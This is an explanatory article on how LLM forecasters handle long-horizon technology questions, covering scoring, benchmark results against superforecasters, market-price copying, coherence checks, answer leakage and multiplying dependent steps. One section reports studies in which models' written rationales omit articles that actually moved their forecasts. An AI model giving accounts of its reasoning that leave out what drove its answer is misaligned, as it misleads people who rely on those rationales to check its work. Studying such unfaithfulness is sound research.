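# Reasoning errors in language model forecasts of long-horizon technology questions

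## Long-horizon technology forecasts and how language models make them

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely a future event is, given as a percentage or a number between 0 and 1. A long-horizon technology question, such as whether a fusion plant will feed power into a public grid before 2037, is about a technical advance, its use or its effects, and resolves three or more years after the forecast. Experts were the first to answer such questions, followed by superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer them too.

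An LLM forecaster is a language model, alone or with search tools and a fixed procedure around it, that gives probabilities for future events, usually with a rationale, the written reasoning behind the number. The best systems now do about as well as skilled humans on questions that resolve within months. On long-term technology questions, a model may make mistakes when multiplying the probabilities of the steps toward an invention, answer a narrower question than the one asked, give too much weight to present conditions, assume that the pace of change will stay the same, or treat proof that something can work as a sign that people will use it. Few model forecasts with horizons of several years have resolved, so most evidence about their quality comes from shorter-term questions.

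### Resolution criteria

No one can score the question "Will fusion power arrive by 2037?" until it has resolution criteria, the wording that defines what counts as yes and by what date. The criteria need to specify whether an experimental reactor counts if it exports electricity for ten seconds, whether the plant must produce more energy than it consumes, and whose measurement to use. Even published questions leave such gaps. One item in a standard test set asks whether an infrastructure disaster will be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack, so whoever resolves it has to decide how many attributions are enough.

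Small changes in a question's criteria can greatly change the right answer. Suppose two questions about fusion power have the same deadline. One requires a single plant to deliver power once, so it concerns feasibility, or whether something can be shown to work at least once. The other requires fusion to supply 1% of a country's electricity, so it concerns adoption, or how widely people use a technology once it is available. A sensible forecaster might give the first question several times the probability of the second.

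### Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one forecast it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

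Scores from an election give a sense of scale. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, reported in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) that its forecasters averaged 0.086 on 16 races the day before the vote, compared with 0.101 for prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Those figures assume a result in Alaska, where votes were still being counted, but the other result would have widened the gap. In Iowa, the forecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%, for scores of 0.23 and 0.32 by the formula above.

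Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance and about twenty of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at 20%. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still reason badly.

Suppose a model says 20% to every question on a long list. Half are feasibility questions with a true chance of 35%, and half are adoption questions with a true chance of 5%. Events on the list happen (35 + 5) / 2 = 20% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. It is also wrong about every single question, too low on one half and too high on the other, and the errors cancel. The Brier score picks up the loss:

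| | Model says 20% | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility questions (true chance 35%) | 0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.04 = 0.250 | 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 |
| Adoption questions (true chance 5%) | 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.070 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| Average | 0.160 | 0.1375 |

The difference, 0.0225, is 0.15 squared, because each of the model's forecasts is 15 percentage points from the true probability. In general, the expected penalty equals the average squared distance between the stated and true probabilities. With real forecasts, nobody knows the true probabilities. An analyst would see a score of 0.160, which is better than 0.25, and a perfect calibration chart, and might well conclude that the model had accounted for the difference between a working prototype and a mass market.

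Human crowd forecasts generally matched observed event rates in an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts, with horizons from hours to years. However, the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026).

### How an LLM forecaster arrives at a number

A language model on its own has little or no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. Developers therefore build forecasting systems around the model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) documents one such system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, and measures what most of its parts contribute.

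The model starts by searching. It writes a query, reads the results and uses them to choose the next query. On a set of 498 questions, this kind of search improved the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140. Search helped far more in a live test on 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days, where the model scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The score without search was worse than forecasting 50% every time.

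Many systems also split the question into parts. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), a planner breaks each question into a few angles, separate solvers collect evidence on each in parallel, and an aggregator merges their reports. For the fusion question, the angles might be reactor performance, funding, licensing and the record of earlier promises. If the planner leaves out a relevant angle, evidence on it may never enter the forecast.

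Next the model drafts a rationale and a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for forecasting bots, uses one standard prompt for its own entries. In it, Metaculus asks the model for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in no, a scenario that ends in yes, and then the probability. Metaculus also tells the model that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That advice is sound for a question that closes in six weeks, but much less obviously so for one that closes in ten years.

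One forecast is not enough because a model's runs on the same question differ. A run may miss a key article or use the wrong base rate (how often events of a chosen class have happened in the past). Alur and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.1182 with a single forecast and 0.1140 with the plain average of ten (lower is better). Averaging helps because the Brier score squares errors. Two forecasts of 0% and 100% have an average score of 0.5 whether or not the event happens, while their mean, 50%, scores 0.25.

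When a further model read all ten drafts and made its own forecast, the score was 0.1168, worse than that of the plain average, because the model gave outlying forecasts too much weight. A supervisor improved the score to 0.1125 by looking for factual disagreements among the drafts, running new searches to settle them, and replacing the average only when it had high confidence in the change.

The last step is a statistical correction. Language models' forecasts are too close to 50%; Alur and colleagues describe events with a true chance of around 85% for which the model forecasts 60%. They correct this with Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3 and converts the result back to a probability. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 20% becomes 8%, and 10% becomes 2%. With this step, the full system scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the median superforecaster on the same questions.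 Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven of the platform's own analyses, reports a gain of 0.016 from the same kind of recalibration on yes-or-no questions. It also reports that 38% of winning bots in one tournament kept their probabilities between a set minimum and maximum, because one confident error can erase a season's gains.

There is some reason to doubt this final adjustment at longer horizons. It corrects for hedging, so it makes forecasts worse when the model isn't hedging. The model in the example above gives 20% and is perfectly calibrated. The adjustment lowers its probability to 8% and raises its expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.174. Developers chose the correction because it helps on questions that resolve soon. Nobody can yet check whether models hedge in the same way about technology in 2036, because the outcomes aren't known.

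### Where models stand against the best humans

Most of the evidence comes from two ongoing comparisons. One is the Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which uses two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict, while "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In 2024 the leading models only matched the median forecast in a survey of the general public, and superforecasters clearly beat them.

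The gap then narrowed. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard from April 20, 2026, on which superforecasters scored 70.9 and the best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 67.9. The scores are on an index derived from the Brier score, and higher is better. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system is exactly as accurate as superforecasters and could not reject it. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, so these results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank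 above superforecasters on market questions.

Metaculus runs the other comparison, FutureEval, in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions over the same months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives its full history. The scores below compare a team of the best bots with the team of professionals, in points per question. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

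| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that either side was better. The best people still lead individually, but by less than before. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot that summer, compared with nine of ten in the spring. Parity also holds only for the top bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which suggests that an arbitrary chatbot may not forecast as well as a tuned system.

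Open tournaments have produced similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted bots in five of the top ten places of the Metaculus Cup that August, including first place. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, nonetheless calls these "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. The blogger Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The summer figures support "equal" for teams, but do not yet support "beat".

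### Objections to the parity claim, and replies

Good Judgment objected within days of the July announcement. *Not So Fast* pointed out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, whereas teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but it is clearly right about the date. The Forecasting Research Institute had already listed this among its caveats, saying that the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

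A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025) raised the opposite objection, that the comparison is unfair to models. The commenter thought one model's forecast shouldn't be compared with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, since the median beats most of the crowd's members. This objection applies to a single model that forecasts once, but less to Cassi, whose entry is itself an ensemble. The best answer to the complaint that the human forecasts are out of date is FutureEval, where professionals make new forecasts each season and models still perform nearly as well.

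The dispute over market prices is more damaging. For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants in its main tournament the market price from the day it built the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026) then found, in *The Copier Line*, that a forecaster who simply repeated the price would score 70.93 on the index. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the score for copying.

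Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better, although Cassi's system (uncorrected p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (uncorrected p = 0.017) came close. Alur and colleagues had earlier noticed that the best LLM forecaster in the original ForecastBench study did worse on market questions than the price alone, scoring 0.109 against 0.096, even though its prompt included the price.

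Several replies weaken this criticism. The humans also saw the price, and some superforecasters openly relied on it in their rationales. The institute had itself disclosed that access to the price helps models. As Dominus says, a forecast close to the price does not prove copying, because good independent reasoning would also produce a forecast near a good price. Alur and colleagues' system did not see prices and still scored 0.085 on those market questions, better than the market's 0.096.

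That last result comes from a backtest, a trial on questions whose answers were already known. Search results can leak those answers, but Alur and colleagues estimated that only 1.65% of theirs did, and they found almost no effect on the score. Metaculus still does not accept backtests as proof of parity. On busier markets, the system lost its advantage, scoring 0.1258 against 0.1106 for the market price (lower is better). A blend that gave the model about a third of the weight scored 0.106, so the model's forecasts contained some information that the price did not reflect.

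In FutureEval, the organizers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy the people they compete against, but they could still copy prices from other sites. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market but, according to its own rationale, "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The July claim is therefore reasonably well supported as a claim about final accuracy, but it is much weaker as evidence that models reason their way to the answer without help.

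### Why the record says little about ten years out

Every strong result above comes from short-horizon questions. The spring round of FutureEval asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock listing before March 15, and all its questions resolved between January and May 2026. Much of the skill on such questions is finding the right news item quickly. For example, Alur and colleagues show that a market on Grok 4's release date jumped to between 95% and 99% once Elon Musk announced the date. No article published in 2026 can settle a long-horizon question such as whether fusion plants will supply a grid in 2036.

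Market prices also help less with long-horizon questions, because few liquid markets run for ten years. Alur and colleagues themselves warn that access to prices can hide differences in ability that would matter where no price exists. Dominus adds that half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means they are nearly decided. Long-horizon technology questions are rarely that close to being settled.

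Systems that forecast long-horizon questions are also hard to improve because feedback takes years. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) includes a small tournament every two weeks, which developers use to find bugs and test changes. Two thirds of the winning bot makers in one survey reviewed their systems' misses by hand. But a developer who changes a system for ten-year questions in 2026 won't learn until 2036 whether the change helped, and by then the underlying model will be long obsolete. Human experts face the same wait. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argued that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

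Skill at one kind of short-term question may not carry over even to another. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse at conditional questions (how likely one event is if another happens) than at ordinary ones. Both top human forecasters and models have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts on each dataset question at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. The first round was in July 2024, so its three-year forecasts cannot be scored until July 2027, and its ten-year forecasts until 2034. As of December 2026, only the horizons of up to one year have any outcomes. The dataset questions are also far more about share prices and conflict counts than about technology. Market questions can run longer, some to 2050. Until a market question resolves, the original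 design scores a forecast by its distance from the current crowd forecast, which rewards agreement with the crowd.

Long-horizon questions that resolve early are also a skewed sample. A question such as "Will this happen before 2037?" can resolve yes in any year, but it usually cannot resolve no until the deadline. Anyone who scores such questions in 2030 will find that most of the resolved ones are yeses, so a forecaster who was too optimistic about everything will look very accurate.

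## How a reasoning error is told apart from bad luck

A reasoning error is a fault in how a forecaster turns evidence into a probability. A forecaster who reasons well can still be wrong because the evidence was missing or false, or because of bad luck. Suppose a model gives fusion a 10% chance of supplying a grid before 2037, and a plant does so in 2035. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got for saying 50%. But 10% may still have been the right probability, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

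One bad miss should lower confidence in a forecaster, but it doesn't prove an error. Suppose a model gave an event a 10% chance and the event happened, and the only alternative is that the true chance was 60%. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the model's 10% was right should now be 60% sure of it (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and 0.09 / 0.15 = 60%).

### Outcomes in bulk

Luck tends to average out over many forecasts. If a forecaster correctly gives a 10% chance to each of ten independent events, two or more of them will happen 26% of the time. Out of a hundred such events, about ten should happen, with a standard deviation of three, so twenty would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. Smaller differences in accuracy take more questions to detect. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,417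 short-horizon questions, enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score.

A systematic fault can be told apart from bad luck when there are enough outcomes. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, on questions drawn from the news. When the model stated 93% confidence in its answer, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% confidence it was right 44% of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation for these gaps across 3,020 answers, but the figures don't identify the cause. The model may have relied on weak articles, counted one story twice or learned to state high numbers.

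When questions share a cause, a forecaster can get many of them right or wrong through a single piece of luck. A hundred technology questions about 2035 might all depend on how fast AI research goes. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, the hundred carry about as much information as nine independent questions (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 9.2). Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how a forecaster could exploit such correlations. In 2023, with the next US presidential election at even odds, it could pick a winner and make all its forecasts about American politics in 2025 fit that guess. It would have a 50% chance of doing extremely well by luck.

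Long-horizon technology questions have hardly any outcomes to pool, so other kinds of evidence have to do most of the work.

### Coherence checks and the arbitrage measure

A coherence check tests whether a forecaster's probabilities for logically related questions are consistent, so it can find errors before the outcome is known. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one of those probabilities is wrong whether or not the event happens.

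*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of such a clash by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. The trader deals with an imaginary market maker whose opening prices are the model's probabilities. Moving the price of an event from *a* to *p* earns the trader ln(*p*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't, where a negative value is a loss.

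Suppose a model gives 70% to the fusion question in one wording and 40% in another wording with the same meaning. The trader moves both prices to the same *p* and earns:

- if fusion succeeds, ln(*p*/0.7) + ln(*p*/0.4)
- if it fails, ln((1 − *p*)/0.3) + ln((1 − *p*)/0.6)

The guaranteed profit is largest when these two amounts are equal, which happens when the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are √((0.7/0.3) × (0.4/0.6)) = 1.247, so *p* = 0.555. The trader then earns −0.232 + 0.327 = 0.095 if fusion succeeds and 0.394 − 0.299 = 0.095 if it fails. For any two probabilities *a* and *b* given to the same event, the measure is −2 ln(√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))), which is zero only when *a* = *b*.

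A model's answers vary a little from run to run, so Paleka and colleagues count a failure only when the profit reaches 0.01. That is roughly the profit when two wordings of a question get 50% and 60%, as in the example above. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where the same 10-point gap gives a larger profit. Answers of 1% and 11%, for example, give 0.057. This is useful for long-horizon technology questions, many of which deserve small probabilities.

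The same method works for conditional forecasts. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that a fusion plant supplies a grid before 2037, and a 20% chance that, if one does, fusion also reaches 1% of some country's electricity by then. The chance of both must be 10%. If the model gives 20% for both, the guaranteed profit is 0.020, which is a clear failure. The check doesn't show which of the three forecasts is wrong.

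The table shows four of the ten checks and how often GPT-4o failed each one on questions resolving by 2028. The last two columns give the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score across about a dozen forecasters. A positive number means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | GPT-4o failures | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
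|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 49% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 37% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 7% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The failure rates are rare long-horizon evidence, since the questions date from October 2024 and run to January 2028. However, they cover only one model, which is now old, and many of the questions are not about technology but about subjects ranging from Australian growth to a Swiss referendum on joining the European Union. The correlations come from questions that resolved within months, in mid-2024.

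General ability explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy. The same forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The condition check clearly predicts Brier scores better than MMLU does, but the opposites check does not predict them on news questions. Adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

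FutureSearch, the company behind the 1,417 questions, found a similar link between consistency and accuracy among nine newer agents. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, was also the most accurate. FutureSearch built its own test from 1,907 questions that had already resolved, according to Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page. It argues that reasonable-looking forecasts are rarely both consistent and wrong, because their errors would all have to be coordinated, though it accepts that an agent could be perfectly consistent and useless by answering 50% to every question.

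That argument is less reassuring for forecasts of technology in 2036. A model that underestimates change will be wrong in the same direction across many questions, and its forecasts may still be highly consistent with each other. A large inconsistency that persists over repeated runs is therefore good evidence of an error, but passing consistency checks is only weak evidence of sound reasoning.

### Comparison with others who had the same information

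Another way to remove the effect of luck is to compare the model with a better forecaster who had only the information available at the time. If that forecaster said 40% and the model said 10%, the gap existed before the outcome was known. Liptay and colleagues use a more accurate forecaster in this way, so their judgment of an agent's reasoning doesn't depend on the outcome.

A market price can serve the same purpose. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave their models an information cutoff of July 1, 2026, and compared them with Polymarket prices from about a minute before it. On the 54 questions with a price, six of the eight models that could search scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50. These results give little sign that traders, on average, drew better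 conclusions from public information than those six models did.

This comparison works only if the other forecaster is better at the kind of question being asked. No person or market has a long record of forecasting technology ten years ahead, so a disagreement on such a question shows that at least one forecaster is wrong, but not which one.

Giving people the same evidence as the model helps show whether an error came from the evidence or from how the model used it. If careful readers of the same ten articles reach the same wrong number, the articles are probably the cause. Metaculus' tournaments don't test this, because bots and professionals answer the same questions without working from a shared set of documents. A frozen collection of documents, like the one Liptay and colleagues built for their agents, would make such a test practical.

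### Expert readings and hindsight

An expert who reads a rationale can find faults that a score doesn't show, such as a misread deadline or a fact about the wrong product. But readers can also mistake a good story for good reasoning. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of rationales from forecasting tournaments, guards against this by defining patterns such as analogy, causal reasoning and statistical reasoning, and setting expectations for how each relates to accuracy. The expectation for causal reasoning is neutral, because earlier work suggests that causal reasoning comes more easily than statistical reasoning but isn't necessarily more accurate.

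Hindsight is harder to guard against. A reader who knows that the fusion plant opened will tend to see encouraging news items as clues that the model missed. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much hindsight can differ from forecasting skill. After each of 345 questions resolved, an automated system graphed the events that had led to the outcome. The researchers then measured how many of the five most important events appeared in a model's own graph, with similar wording and a date within seven days.

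Agents with live web access, which could read later news, gave the right answer 88.8% of the time but recovered only 10.5% of those events. Chi and colleagues call the measure deliberately strict and don't treat the graphs as perfect accounts of causes. It is also flawed as a test for reasoning errors, because it gives no credit to a forecaster who properly weighed a serious risk that never materialized. It would be fairer to have the experts read the rationales without knowing the outcomes, and to include rationales behind forecasts that turned out well.

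### Two catalogues of errors

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The questions cover January to July 2025, with 25 in each of six fields, including technology. Each model answered each question once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. Only the news differed, so when a right answer became wrong, the likely cause is how the model used the news. The paper describes three errors in how models did this.

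Rumor overweighting means treating speculation as if it were a decision. For example, a model working from memory predicted with 85% confidence that tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that described such a rise as likely, it predicted with 65% confidence that they would, but they did not.

Definition drift occurs when added context changes how the model interprets a term. One question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. From memory, the model interpreted MATS as an academic program and correctly answered yes. It answered no when given snippets, most of which were about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

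Recency bias means giving the latest news too much weight relative to the longer history. One model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 would not be above 6050 on June 13, but reversed its forecast after reading about record highs.

The MATS case is clearly a reasoning error because the model answered about the wrong thing, which would be true whatever happened in March. The stock market case is much weaker evidence of a reasoning error. The model wrongly answered yes with a confidence of 0.54, close to even odds, and the index might easily have closed higher.

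The main text gives one example of each error but no frequencies. News lowered accuracy on technology questions by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the four models. But with 25 questions, a change of 16 points is only four answers. On finance questions, news raised accuracy for all four models.

The Brier scores in this study also look unreliable. Karkar and Chopra report that GPT-4.1, without news, answered 88% of geopolitics questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.40. If each probability was on the same side of 50% as the model's answer, the worst possible score is 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, which is better than the reported score. Perhaps they scored some of the model's confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

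Wang and colleagues published the other catalogue in October 2026, with newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their benchmark, FABench, has 287 questions, including 27 about technology. The median horizon is 62 days. For each question, they averaged the models' Brier scores and checked whether the average was worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Access to search lowered the average from above 0.25 to below it on 41 questions and did the reverse on 11. On another 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the average was above 0.25 both with and without search. No model did better than a constant 50% forecast on 28 of those.

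Any forecaster scores worse than a 50% forecast when the outcome they considered less likely happens. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 75% to the likelier side of every question would also score worse on a quarter of them. The 76 questions are therefore worth checking for reasoning errors, but some of them surely reflect bad luck. Even the 28 are weak evidence of error by themselves, since bad luck tends to affect models that read the same news on the same questions.

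The better evidence comes from eight questions for which the researchers traced what the models had read and how they used it. The researchers found three recurring faults.

- **Preferring unofficial reports to newer official statements.** One question asked whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight in its Gaganyaan program by September 15. With only a news archive, every model gave at most 40%. With web search instead, four models gave between 50% and 75%. Two of them relied on a launch window relayed on social media, although the program's head had more recently pointed to the end of 2026 or later. No launch took place.
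- **Applying correct evidence to the wrong case.** Models gave at most 35% to the US Mint releasing a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by September 15. They had applied the long production schedule of a gold coin to every such coin, and missed a $1 coin on a faster track.
- **Following a consensus that proves wrong.** Models gave 72% to 99% to Disney's live-action *Moana* earning more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast.

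The coin case fits the definition of a reasoning error best, because the mistake is visible without knowing the outcome. The space case fits nearly as well. The film case is doubtful, because it is usually sensible to trust forecasts that nearly all point the same way. A model that said 72% may have reasoned well and been unlucky, though 99% is hard to defend.

Both catalogues also have a selection problem. The researchers looked for these faults in forecasts that had gone wrong, but a habit such as trusting a specific unofficial report may have helped on other questions. To show that the habit makes forecasts worse overall, someone would have to count how often it appears and compare the scores of forecasts with and without it.

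### Leaked answers and skewed question sets

Most of this evidence comes from backtests, in which a model can reason badly and still score well if the answer has leaked. Paleka, Goel and colleagues note that the question alone can give the answer away, because a question that closed before its deadline has usually resolved yes. They found flaws of this kind in at least 3.8% of one earlier test set and 10% of another. In a third set, written from news articles, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions.

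Search engines can also leak later information into results limited by date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. Models' stated knowledge cutoffs are also approximate, so Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't make it forecast like a model that lacks the knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared the two and found the largest gap in models trained to reason at length, even though their rationales seemed to draw on that knowledge the least. Training dates can matter even when no answers have leaked. FutureSearch cannot rule out that Claude Opus 5 researched better partly because its training ended closer to the test dates, so it was more familiar with the news of the time.

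The share of questions answered yes can hide a forecaster's bias or make an unbiased forecaster look biased. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions written from them tend to have yes answers. In the July set from Wang and colleagues, 62% of answers were yes, compared with 22% in a set of 300 Polymarket questions they built for March. A forecaster who gave every March question a 22% chance of yes would score 58.4 on their index, the same as the best model's score on the July questions. A model that leans toward no would look skilled on the March questions and poor on the July ones, even if its reasoning hadn't changed.

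### Whether the rationale produced the number

Finding errors by reading a model's rationale assumes that the rationale describes how the model reached its probability. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by removing news articles from the model's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those, or 23%, the rationale changed no more than it does between two runs on the same prompt. The article had influenced the forecast in these cases, but a reader comparing the rationales would not have noticed.

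The 23% is a rough figure. Each probability averaged only three runs, so chance may explain some of the five-point moves, and the comparison of rationales was based on overlapping words and characters. In a more reassuring test, the researchers inserted one misleading article per question. The model relied on the article and openly cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and relied on it without mentioning it on 2.5%.

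A further experiment tested how much the reasoning contributes. The researchers had a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer it most often gave after reasoning, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Where the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. A flawed step in such a rationale may justify a forecast that was already mostly fixed, and correcting the step might not change the forecast.

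These are small models answering questions about the news, and larger ones may differ. But *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), which reviews research on reasoning models in general, reports that rationales don't necessarily become more faithful as models grow or improve. It also reports that editing the written reasoning often leaves the final answer unchanged.

Analysts can use the same kind of test on long-horizon questions because it doesn't require a known outcome. Suppose a model's forecast gives fusion a 20% chance by 2037, and its explanation lists slow licensing as the main obstacle. An analyst can add the premise that regulators have already approved the plant and repeat the question several times. If the average forecast stays at 20%, licensing was probably not the reason it was low.

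## Multiplying steps as if they were independent

A rationale for a low forecast often lists several things that must all go right before the event can happen. A forecaster can turn the list into a number by estimating the chance of each step and multiplying. This is conjunctive decomposition, and it rests on the chain rule of probability. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

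and longer lists follow the same pattern. The rule is a theorem, so it always holds, but each later step needs the probability it would have if all the earlier steps had already succeeded. Someone who uses today's probabilities instead is assuming that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chances of the others.

Suppose a company will supply fusion power to a grid before 2037 if five things happen, and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance today.

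| Step | Chance judged from today | Chance if all earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor design produces more electricity than it uses | 70% | 70% |
| Investors pay for a full plant | 70% | 80% |
| Regulators approve the plant | 70% | 85% |
| Suppliers deliver the parts on time | 70% | 90% |
| A grid operator connects the plant | 70% | 90% |
| Product | 17% | 39% |

The two columns can describe the same beliefs, but only the right-hand column gives the correct answer. For example, investors might be 80% likely to pay for a plant if the design works and 47% likely if it doesn't, which averages to 70%.

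Conditional probabilities tend to rise along a list like this because the steps share causes. Suppose fusion engineering is either easy or hard, with equal probability, and each step has a 90% chance of success in the easy case and a 50% chance in the hard one. Before any step is attempted, each has a 70% chance. But success at the first step is evidence that the engineering is easy, so the chance of the second rises to 76%. If each step succeeds in turn, the chances of the next three are 81%, 84% and 87%. The chance that all five succeed is therefore 31%, nearly twice the 17% that comes from multiplying the five 70% chances together.

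If five steps each have a 70% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen could be anything from zero to 70%, depending on how the steps are related. Multiplying the chances can also give an answer that is too high, as it does when two steps compete for the same money or engineers and success at one makes the other less likely.

A list can also include a step that the event doesn't need. If the forecaster adds that the plant must make a profit, and gives that a 50% chance, the product falls from 39% to 19%, although an unprofitable plant would still count as a yes.

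The list can also leave out another route to the same result. If a government laboratory has an independent 15% chance of supplying a grid by the same date, the event doesn't happen only if both projects fail, so its probability is 1 − (0.61 × 0.85) = 48%. If both projects rely on the same magnets, they would tend to fail together and the laboratory would add less than nine percentage points, so assuming independence here would make the forecast too high.

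### The conjunction fallacy

People also make the opposite mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this conjunction fallacy in 1983 with a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) recounts that 85% of participants chose the second answer. The first is at least as likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

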